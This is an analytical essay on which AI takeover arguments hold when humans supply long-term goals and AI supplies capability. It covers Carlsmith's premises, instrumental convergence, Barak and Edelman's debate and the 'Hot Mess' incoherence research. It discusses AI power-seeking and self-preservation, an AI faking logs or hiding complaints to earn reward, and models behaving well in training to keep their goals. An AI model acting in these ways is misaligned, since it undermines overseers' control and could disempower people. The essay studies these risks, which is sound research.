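# When humans set the long-term goals and incoherent AI supplies the capability: which AI takeover conclusions survive

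## What takeover arguments assume about the AI's goals

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated how likely one is since the late 2000s, and scholars of international relations have now joined them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers of an American race with China to build superhuman AI: being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. It cites a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

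Most takeover arguments assume an AI with a goal of its own, which it pursues for years and in every situation it meets. Such an AI has high *coherence*, the degree to which a system's behaviour, across situations and over time, fits the pursuit of one stable set of goals. Many people doubt that AI systems will ever behave like that. Takeover could still be a risk if they are right, because an AI without a long-term goal can work for somebody who has one. A head of state or a company leader, for example, could be the AI's *principal*, the person or group whose goals it works for, and use it as skilled labour. Whether a takeover argument still holds when a human supplies the goal depends on which of its premises require a coherent AI.

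### The standard argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI becomes capable enough for a *decisive strategic advantage*: a lead in capability large enough to let its holder overpower all opposition and dominate the world.
2. The AI has long-term goals.
3. Those goals are wrong, in that they differ from what people want.
4. Power and resources help with almost any goal.
5. So the AI seizes power.

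The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom held that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by being the first to become superintelligent, and combined this with two theses from an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would seek them. Bostrom's list of such intermediate aims also includes staying in existence and keeping one's goals unchanged.

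This reasoning relies heavily on the AI having goals about the future. Bostrom begins the case for self-preservation with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". Such an agent can do more for its goal if it survives, so it has a reason to survive. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing the goal, since a later self with a different goal would work for something else. Without a goal about the future, an agent has neither reason. For example, a system whose only objective is to finish its current translation gains almost nothing by surviving until next year.

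By contrast, the claim about a decisive strategic advantage depends only on capability, and it leaves open who will hold the advantage. Rendall and colleagues consider both a state that uses superintelligence to place itself above all others and a superintelligence that escapes control and takes that position itself.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a longer and more careful version. It concerns systems with three properties. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. It does *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has *strategic awareness* if that model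 represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

Carlsmith then states six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. He first put the probability that all six hold at roughly 5%, then raised it to above 10% within about a year. The labels in the table come from a critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026).

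| Premise | Content | What it needs from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Systems with all three properties become possible and affordable to build | Capability, and planning towards some objective, however brief |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | Nothing further |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet look attractive to deploy | Objectives that can be wrong |
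| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | Enough coherence to see a bid for power through |
| Disempowerment | This grows until almost all humans have permanently lost power | Coherence over a long period, or something else that keeps people from recovering control |
| Catastrophe | The loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | Nothing: this is a judgement about value |

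Carlsmith tried to assume as little coherence as possible. His definition of agentic planning does not require objectives that are simple, long-term or constant across circumstances. A system can meet the definition while it works on an assigned task, even if it has no objectives between tasks. So the fact that AI systems do not maximise a single quantity across their whole existence does not refute his argument.

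The argument becomes less certain when it moves from a flawed objective to a bid for power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns, but supplies only one in certain storms. This is a bad failure, but the AI does not hack into extra computers or resist the engineers who come to fix it, and it does not threaten the whole future. Carlsmith expects worse from an AI that plans and understands its situation, because it can notice that power would help. To stay harmless, it would have to overlook that fact every time it plans. This prediction depends on how robustly the AI plans, and Carlsmith says the step from a flawed objective to power-seeking is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

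### When power is useful and when an agent seeks it

Thorstad distinguishes Goal Realization, the claim that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would likely seek power. He argues that defenders of the takeover argument move too easily from the first to the second. Money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Pursuit is also too weak for the takeover argument, since most people pursue some money and influence but very few pursue total and permanent control over humanity. The argument needs what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would likely seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower everyone else.

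*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more modest claim mathematically. The agent in Tarsney's model moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each branch gives the agent access to a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and a branch confers more power if its set is larger in a suitable sense. He then assumes total ignorance about the agent's goals and draws its utility function (a number for how good each outcome is) at random, favouring no outcome in advance. If one branch offers everything another offers and more, the random agent never does worse by taking it, and to that extent power is a convergent goal.

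But many branches cannot be ranked this way. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, each of which can lead to the same four outcomes. On the first, it can rule out any one outcome, and the other three then have probability 1/3 each. On the second, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that scores one outcome 0 and the rest 1 prefers the first branch, where it can expect a score of 1 rather than 5/6. If it instead scores one outcome 1 and the rest 0, it prefers the second, where it can expect 1/2 rather than 1/3. So no ranking of the two branches by power can predict the agent's choice without knowing what the agent wants.

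But for any agent of Tarsney's kind, no position is better than absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. His result therefore predicts most when a decisive strategic advantage is within reach, and rather little when even the most powerful actors face rivals and heavy risks. Carlsmith similarly observes that few people would devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

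Tarsney's paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so it ranks everything by one consistent standard at every node of the tree. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption", and it is about as pure a form of coherence as there is. Goal Pursuit depends on it, but Goal Realization doesn't, because power would be useful for a goal whether or not anybody pursues the goal steadily.

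### Grace's objection

Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts disputes this assumption in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every good opportunity to do so. A utility maximiser takes every such opportunity by definition, but this is not, she writes, "a law of physical systems".

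Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A slightly better device has a cleverer heating algorithm, and a better one still also controls the windows. At the far end is a machine that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. Only the far end resembles the AI of the takeover argument. Humans fall somewhere short of it, and Grace thinks that useful AI systems could fall well short of humans. She imagines a robot made of an enormous number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house. No part of it searches for strange new ways to tidy or pushes it towards greater consistency. Another example is an AI that acts like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would forecast the market and plan strategy, but it would not invent nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains, because its designers did not give it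 that behaviour.

Grace doubts that commercial pressure will turn AI systems into maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and if maximisers are as destructive as the takeover argument implies, customers have a reason to avoid them.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) replies that an AI may respond to the usefulness of power even if it has no overall goal and is just a bundle of competing habits, each triggered by its context. Very capable systems will probably plan, because planning is such a flexible way of solving problems, and a system that plans can see what power is good for. Habits that involve no planning can also lead an AI to grab resources, because this sometimes works and training keeps habits that work.

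This is a good reply for single episodes of power-seeking. Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that current AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and such behaviour requires no goal that outlasts the task. But the reply leaves open whether these episodes would accumulate into lasting control. If an AI seizes extra computing power to finish one job, then does so again to finish another job that undoes the first, it has sought power twice without getting any closer to taking over. Grace's objection therefore weakens Disempowerment more than Power-Seeking. It does not refute Disempowerment, because Carlsmith's premise concerns power-seeking in aggregate, and many uncoordinated failures might together leave people unable to recover control. That scenario differs from one in which an AI carries out a long-term plan, and it needs a separate argument.

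Grace also explains why goal-directed AI is worth money. A system without goals might do almost the same mental work, but it would need an agent, such as a person, to look at the objective and decide what to do about it. Her point is about economics, but it also describes how an incoherent AI could serve a very coherent human.

### Two things called incoherence

People who call AI systems incoherent may have either of two defects in mind, and the defects have little to do with each other.

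*Goal incoherence* means having no stable long-term goal of one's own, or having goals that change with the context. A taxi driver at work is an everyday example. The driver may be excellent at reaching the destination each passenger names, but the day's route as a whole leads nowhere in particular.

*Execution error* means failing at a task one was set, especially in ways that vary from one attempt to the next. For example, a home baker who has wanted the same loaf every Sunday for years might leave out the salt one week and overheat the oven another. These mistakes don't mean that the baker lacks a goal.

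An AI system can perform inconsistently and still have long-term goals, and it can lack such goals even if it performs consistently. Researchers sometimes measure *error incoherence*, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between attempts rather than from a consistent bias. Whether high or low, this figure is no evidence about whether the system has long-term goals.

A human with a long-term plan can make up for an AI's lack of one, but the plan does not make the AI's work reliable. The taxi driver would cross the country, without changing at all, if a single passenger supplied the itinerary for the whole trip. The baker already has a goal, and being told more firmly what the loaf should be like does not stop the baker from leaving out the salt. Reliability has to come from somewhere else, such as better systems or people who check the output. Someone who dismisses a takeover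 argument because "AI is incoherent" should therefore say which kind of incoherence they mean. Goal incoherence is a reason to doubt that an AI would pursue a takeover of its own, but not that a human could use it for one, while severe enough execution error is a reason to doubt both.

### Misalignment, misuse and power concentration

Once a human enters the story, it takes some care to say what kind of problem a given outcome is.

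An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its principal or developer intends. Carlsmith distinguishes this from incompetence. If an AI tries to make money on the stock market and loses it through a bad forecast, he counts the loss as unintended but not misaligned, just as an employee who gives a bad presentation differs from one who steals from the company. Misalignment need not be disastrous either. Thorstad's example is an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which would be misaligned but would worry nobody.

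*Misuse* is harm that a human intends and an AI system helps cause. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma between misalignment and misuse. A misaligned AI more capable than any human might disempower humanity for its own ends, while an aligned one might let whoever controls it do the same. They observe that catastrophic misuse seems to require an AI that is aligned to a considerable degree, because operators cannot carry out a plan with a system they cannot get to act reliably on their goals.

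The two categories can overlap, since a user and a developer may want different things. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to requests that would shift power, points out that developers' own policies forbid helping with illegitimate concentrations of power. A model that gives such help anyway does what its user intends but not what its developer intends. The harm is best classified by whose aim produces it. If the aim is the user's, the harm is misuse, even if better training by the developer would have prevented it. *PowerBench* makes the same distinction, measuring the help a model gives to a user who seeks to shift power and leaving aside any power-seeking by the model itself.

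*Power concentration* is a small number of people gaining power that others can no longer check, whether through a sudden seizure or gradually. The term describes an outcome, unlike misuse, which is a kind of cause, and the gradual form can happen without anyone planning it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines the extreme form as one in which a few people acquire power, the rest lose theirs, and the arrangement becomes entrenched. According to *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the vast majority would then have no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives.

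None of this requires an AI that acts independently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes some routes to concentrated power in which the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend. It also warns against treating every concentration of power as an existential catastrophe, because a further argument is needed to show how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

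If a human supplies the long-term goal that the standard argument attributes to the AI, and the AI supplies only the skill, the premise about a decisive strategic advantage is unaffected because it doesn't concern goals. Power is as useful to a ruler with a long-term project as to an AI with one, and 80,000 Hours notes that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI seize power could also let the people who control AI seize it. A training failure is no longer needed to explain the wrong goals, since a person can simply have them. It remains open which of the argument's conclusions still follow, and whether each one that does is a case of misalignment, misuse or power concentration.

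## Can a human supply the long-term goal?

A human can take over the AI's part in the standard argument only if the long-term goal can be separated from the skilled work that serves it, and if the resulting team can compete with an AI that has both. *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, makes a detailed case that this is possible as part of an argument against AI takeover. They hold that AI will be most useful for work with short-term goals, and that people who use such AI will be a match for any AI with long-term goals. They wanted to show that humans would stay in charge, and did not address which humans would be in charge or of whom.

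### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it requires planning on the scale of taking over the world, over long periods and in complicated circumstances that involve many other agents. One example is finding a strategy to maximise a company's value over the next decade. Short-term goals include choosing shares today for the best return next week, winning a chess game, writing software to a specification and designing a bridge. An AI with only short-term goals could still act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading on a market.

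Barak and Edelman class designing a bridge as short-term, even though people will want the bridge to stand for a century, because engineers can test the design for stability before anyone builds it. So how long the consequences last matters less than whether somebody can judge the work on its merits when it arrives. Nobody can judge a national strategy that way, because a leader learns whether it was any good by carrying it out.

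Their definition of having a goal refers only to behaviour. An agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal, subject to whatever else it cared about. By this test, a company can have a long-term goal even if most of its employees plan only a few days ahead, and so can a ruler and a thousand AI systems taken together.

### Why loss of control takes two hypotheses

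Barak and Edelman grant that some future AI will far outperform today's humans in many fields. For such an AI to escape human control, they argue, two hypotheses must both be true. They number them, but names are easier to remember:

- *Existence*: there will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
- *Dominance*: in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so that anyone who makes do with short-term AI falls badly behind.

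Existence alone is not enough because the AI would face people who have excellent short-term AI to write their software, secure their networks and design their machines. Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run and staffed entirely by AI. If Dominance is false, the fully AI company has no great advantage, since its rival can have engineers that are just as good.

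The companies then differ only in the top job. Barak and Edelman distinguish two ways AI could help with it. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve something a person can understand, such as market share, and the human decides. An AI chief executive would instead choose a strategy that has no short justification, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves could explain. The company would have to follow the strategy blindly for years to benefit. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

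I̶t̶ is not quite right, though, that loss of control requires Dominance.

Dominance compares kinds of AI, and an AI that is no better than its rivals could still win if it had far more computing power or a long head start. The two-company comparison works when both sides have roughly equal resources. Barak and Edelman end by describing such a world, with plenty of conflict, advanced technology on every side and no single system ahead of the rest.

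### Do returns to skill shrink as the horizon grows?

The main argument against Dominance is that skill at processing information helps less as plans get longer. In weather forecasting, for example, heavy computation improves forecasts of days to weeks, but further out the best models do little better than a simple rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman think economies and societies behave similarly, because they contain many agents who are themselves hard to predict.

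As a hypothetical example, if small errors in a forecast doubled every two days, a forecaster who measured the present a thousand times more precisely could predict about twenty days further ahead, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Measuring it a million times more precisely would add about forty days, and neither gain would help much with a ten-year plan.

In the LessWrong discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that this misapplies chaos theory. The weather stays within a fixed range of states, so information about today eventually stops helping to predict it. Wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries without settling into such a range, and an advantage in growth can widen with time. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 10% a year while a slightly better-run rival grows by 12%, the rival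 is less than 2% ahead after one year and 72% ahead after thirty.

Barak replied that one can split the future into a predictable part, which a fairly simple rule captures best, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. He argued that simple rules do better because complicated ones tend to be more sensitive to noise. Kosoy countered that processes run on many timescales at once, and that a planner can start from the slow ones and work backwards to what to do now.

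I think Kosoy is right that advantages can compound, but this does not show that it takes a long-term planner to get them.

The two extra points of growth might come from better products every quarter, which is the kind of work that short-term AI does. Barak later proposed calling a strategy purely long-term only if progress on short-term measures, in any combination, cannot explain its success. The two sides mainly disagree about how often such strategies decide contests for power, and neither side had much evidence. Another commenter added that a small edge may be enough, since an army might win because it can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy.

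### What the Swedish test scores can show

Barak and Edelman take their evidence about humans from figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from Swedish army entrance examinations. The scores below are averages for men in each occupation, in standard deviations above the mean for all men tested. About one person in six scores more than one standard deviation above the mean.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
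|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

Doctors outscore the heads of large companies on cognitive tests, though the executives earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They find it implausible that companies paying such salaries are all overlooking cleverer candidates.

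The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The bosses of bigger companies score higher than the bosses of smaller ones. Also, as several commenters pointed out, companies select leaders for many traits at once, which lowers the average on each. If leadership depended equally on ten independent traits, one of which was the test score, and companies hired from the top 1% by total, their leaders would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on the test. That is almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies, yet in this example a higher score always helps. Someone ten standard deviations above the mean on the test and average in everything else would have a higher total than 99.9% of people.

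Barak conceded in the thread that he could not rule out a jump in performance at the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000, though he saw no evidence for one. Edelman, commenting as benedelman, agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. But he argued that even if more intelligence would make chief executives better, help from advanced short-term AI might fully substitute for the extra intelligence. For the question of human takeover, this argument matters more than the test scores, because if Edelman is right, a leader with a long-term goal does not have to be brilliant.

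### Can training on short tasks produce long-term goals?

Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, because an AI learns little from a reward that comes only at the end of a long series of steps. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of ten-step attempts reach the reward, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. They also argue that an AI trained on short tasks will reliably acquire a long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with success at those tasks.

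Their example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word. It could make its own text very predictable by writing "blah" over and over, which would score badly on the first few repetitions and very well on the rest. GPT-3 does not do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately rather than its total score over text it wrote itself.

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay described how a long-term goal might arise anyway. A company trains an AI to write code and rewards it for good results in the first hour after release. An AI that fakes the logs or hides users' complaints will also do well. Weeks later the company discovers some of the fakes and trains the AI not to produce them. The AI may learn not to fake anything, or it may learn to avoid only the fakes that people will later discover. The second lesson would give it a goal that extends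 weeks into the future, although the company only wanted code. The commenter's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that this kind of tampering would become a significant problem under the training methods of the time.

Edelman answered that this could happen only if companies ignored the danger, because some of the tampering would come to light and a misaligned AI harms the company that uses it, as a dishonest employee does. Another participant thought that most of the harm would fall on society. Each company would train its AI until the visible trouble stopped, without finding out what had caused it, which the participant compared to the overuse of antibiotics.

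A related worry is that an AI which already has some long-term goal will behave well in training so that training doesn't change the goal. Edelman called this speculative but plausible, and added that Dominance would require it to happen "all the time". He is right on this point, because if only some powerful systems acquire goals of their own, people can still get powerful help from the others, provided they can tell which are which. The exchange makes Existence more likely than the essay suggests, but gives much less support to Dominance. It also means that a human principal's AI staff could include systems with aims of their own, which affects whether the principal would stay in control.

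### Edelman's question

Another commenter argued that an AI with a harmful long-term goal would not need a brilliant plan. Since the future is hard to predict, it could gather money and influence, which would not look suspicious, and act once it had enough. Planning ability below human level might suffice.

Edelman replied by asking why anyone would expect an AI without superhuman planning to take over the world in this way before a human does, given that some humans have long-term goals that world domination would serve and will have short-term AI to help them. The commenter accepted that a competent human with such help plausibly could take over the world, but called this a misuse problem that needs remedies like coordination and government oversight. Edelman thought the same remedies might stop an AI too, as long as it was not much more capable than its human-run adversaries.

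Edelman meant the question as a defence against the AI takeover argument, and it is a good one, but it relies on a human who is at least as dangerous as the AI. Nothing in the case against Dominance makes this human weaker. If short-term AI supplies nearly all of the useful power, an ambitious leader can have nearly all of it without waiting for an AI with long-term goals. Barak wrote in the same thread that a power-seeking AI which plans no better than people would be one more such actor "in a world that already has them". The essay names Stalin, Kim Jong-un and Putin among those who have controlled nuclear weapons, and describes human misuse of AI as real but not its focus.

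The objections to the essay do not reduce the concern about human takeover either. If Kosoy is right that long-range planning gives an advantage, a leader who refuses AI strategists will lose to a rival who uses them, and that rival may well be another human.

Human takeover remains possible, but this does not show that it will happen. Barak and Edelman expect no AI to dominate because every side will have AI, and this is equally a reason to expect that no human will. An argument that a human will take over therefore also needs the premise that one principal has much more AI labour than the others, or some other advantage that AI labour can multiply. The 2022 essay describes a rough balance but does not argue for it. Barak has since become more worried. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, treats takeover by a few people as a separate family of bad outcomes and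 warns that unequal access to computing power could turn into unequal political power.

Whether such a takeover is misuse depends on how much of the goal the human supplied. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a case that is neither clearly misuse nor clearly misalignment. Many companies buy profitable AI systems that devise business strategy, but over the years the systems accumulate resources and influence at the expense of things the buyers don't own or care about. The buyers supplied the goal of profit, but the long-run outcome served a different goal. A head of state who uses AI to gain permanent rule is a much clearer case of misuse.

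### What the human contributes and what the AI can do

The chief executive in Barak and Edelman's human-led company does several jobs, and AI can take over some of them far more easily than others.

| Contribution | What it consists of | What the principal can delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Wanting one outcome rather than another | The sub-goals, but not the aim itself if the project is to remain the principal's |
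| Persistence | Returning to the same aim for years, despite setbacks | Nearly all of it |
| Choice among plans | Deciding which strategy to follow and when to drop it | Drafting, simulation and comparison, and perhaps the decision |
| Office and legitimacy | A position from which people accept orders | The wording of the orders |

Persistence is among the easiest items on the list to hand over, though it sounds like the most human. The commenter whose argument prompted Edelman's question also described a system that is told to write a plan for the greatest long-term profit, carry out the plan's first step, and repeat. Each task is short, but the whole system behaves as if it wanted long-term profit. Edelman at first saw no reason to call its goals short-term. The commenter explained that developers could train the system to write good plans by having it imitate human ones, without waiting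 to see how any plan turned out, and Edelman accepted that this might be a middle ground. A ruler could use the same arrangement. If software gives a fresh AI system the same written aim every morning, the project can continue even though none of the systems remembers the previous day's work. This does not ensure that the work is reliable enough to add up over years.

It is harder to say how much of the choice among plans a human can keep. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover. But they also say that nobody can confidently assess a long-term strategy until someone has carried it out. So a human can check whether each step did what the AI adviser promised, but has to commit to the whole strategy without being confident that it will work. Specifying the steps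 also takes judgement. In Kosoy's example, a group that wants its AI to prevent hacking must first define what would count as success.

The volume of information is another difficulty. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay estimated that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, could read about 1,000 pages of company reports in a day, and that an AI chief executive could take in some thirty million times as much. Either the extra information is useful to whoever makes the final decision, which gives the AI an advantage, or the short-term systems have already settled the decision by the time their summaries reach the human. In the second case, the company has built a long-term planner out of short-term parts and may not need the human at the top. This is a serious objection to the claim that humans will stay in charge, but a weaker objection to human takeover, because a principal who cares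 mainly about the result can approve most recommendations unread and still have set the goal.

A human's clearest advantages over an AI are office and legitimacy. Barak observed that voters choose presidents less for their cognitive ability than for whose side they seem to be on, and that even a perfectly aligned AI would struggle against prejudice. Kosoy replied that an AI could find a human to act as its front, but a human principal would not need one. A president or a company founder already has a position, a staff and people who are used to following instructions, although it is unclear how far those people would go along with a seizure of power.

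That leaves the aim, which a model can write about without having. A participant in the thread had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produce a long-term strategy for the United States. It proposed getting rid of the Bush tax rates and cutting income taxes for ordinary workers, but GPT-2 did not have the goal of lowering taxes. A far better model would write a better strategy, but the strategy's quality would still be no evidence that the model had that goal. Its behavior when nobody has asked about taxes would be better evidence. If it keeps inserting tax cuts into unrelated work for weeks, it has an aim in the sense that takeover arguments require. If it drafts a plan to raise taxes just as readily for the next user, it lacks a stable goal about taxes but can still be a good strategist for someone who has one.

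### When the AI can plan as well

In 2022 Barak and Edelman left open whether AI could devise strategies that play out over years, but assumed for the sake of argument that it could. By July 2026 Barak had written that an OpenAI model clearly "can conceive and execute long-term plans". Barak's evidence was that the model had refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and that the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages.

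By the 2022 definitions, though, refuting a conjecture is a short-term task, because mathematicians can check the result on its merits and no rival changes the problem while the model works. The achievement shows that an AI can sustain a long, intricate line of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about an AI's ability to strategize among millions of people who react to its actions, which is the setting where the argument from chaos was supposed to apply.

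In the same essay Barak reports that when current models fail, they mostly fail in ways related to the task. They may follow the letter of an instruction and miss its point, or break common-sense limits to finish the task. They mostly do not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He presents this as an impression, cites no measurements, and says it could change as models become more capable. If he is right on both counts, today's models can plan at length without having long-term goals of their own, which is the combination a human principal would want.

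In the two-company comparison, a person ran the human-led company because an AI would have been little or no better at the job. If AI becomes a good strategist too, human direction would be a choice made by owners, voters or the person in charge, who could change their minds. It would also be open to more people. A would-be autocrat in 2022 needed a talent for strategy or willing advisers who had it. With an AI that plans well for whoever instructs it, the would-be autocrat could get by with an aim, a position and enough computing power.

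## Can an unreliable AI carry out a human's long plan?

A would-be autocrat with a goal, a position of authority and enough computing power still needs the AI to carry out a plan over months or years. The AI's mistakes might prevent this, because a long plan contains many tasks and one unnoticed failure can ruin whatever depends on it.

### Are smarter systems less coherent?

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tested whether more intelligent things are less coherent. He recruited fourteen volunteers who had PhDs or were working towards one, mostly in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed sixty entities, including AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five volunteers ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal could explain their behaviour. Within each kind of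 entity, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

This is weak evidence, since it consists of the opinions of a few acquaintances with similar training. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the question differently. They may also have rated clever creatures as less coherent because they did not understand the creatures' behavior. A crow might be as consistent as a sea anemone but do more things that puzzle an observer.

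Even if the pattern is real, smarter systems may still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If a new AI has ten times the capability of its predecessor but applies 40% of it coherently instead of 80%, it is still five times as effective. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of later research on the same idea, gave the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees but can do far more.

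### Measuring inconsistent errors

That later research is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among the co-authors. They gave AI models the same question many times, usually at least thirty, and divided the error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Then:

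error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, while a score of 1 means its answers are right on average and all of its error comes from variation between them.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on fixing bugs in real software, and on questions about matters such as the models' own survival. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

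In all of these settings, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. One reason could be that harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts had clearly higher error incoherence than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence on easy questions but somewhat higher error incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

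When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same.

They expect inconsistent errors to persist because only a tiny fraction of possible systems consistently pursue one goal, and because small deviations accumulate unless something corrects them. The critique quotes a reply by another of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5, that only a tiny fraction of possible systems write grammatical English either, but training reliably produces systems that do. This reply rebuts the argument from rarity, but the point about accumulating deviations still holds, and it matters more to someone with a long plan.

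### Why the more "incoherent" system can be the better tool

Error incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much error there is. Here are two hypothetical systems:

| System | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence | Error after averaging ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0011 |

System B is far more "incoherent" than A but has a tenth of the error. Averaging ten independent attempts also removes about 89% of B's error, compared with 9% of A's, because B's errors are mostly inconsistent and averaging reduces errors of that kind. A principal who could choose between them should therefore choose B.

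*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the same objection with more extreme numbers, and adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. It also argues that the "Hot Mess" paper overstates the effect of scale. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, error incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Bias also need not come from a wrong goal, since a small model that keeps missing the optimiser's target may just lack the ability to reach it.

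A reply from the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The critique accepts the finding about longer tasks.

The ratio also combines failures that have different causes and remedies. Suppose an AI is told at the start of a long job not to delete customer records, and eight hours later it deletes some. It may have lost track of the instruction, in which case a reminder just before the deletion would have helped. If it never checked whose records they were, it needs a rule to check before it acts. Or it may have considered the instruction but given more weight to a deadline, in which case neither remedy would help much.

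A principal should therefore look at how often the AI fails on tasks of a given length, and whether anyone can catch and repair the failures, rather than at error incoherence.

### The arithmetic of supervision

Suppose a skilled programmer would need 100 hours for a harmless project, such as a booking system for a chain of sports halls. Suppose also that the AI has a *half-life* of 10 hours, meaning that it has a 50% chance of completing a 10-hour task and each further 10 hours halves that chance. Its probability of completing a task of t hours is then 2^(−t/10), which is about 0.1% for the whole project.

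Splitting the project into 100 one-hour tasks helps only if each task is checked, and repeated if the check finds a failure. The AI completes each task with a probability of 93.3%, so without checks the chance that all 100 succeed is still 0.1%.

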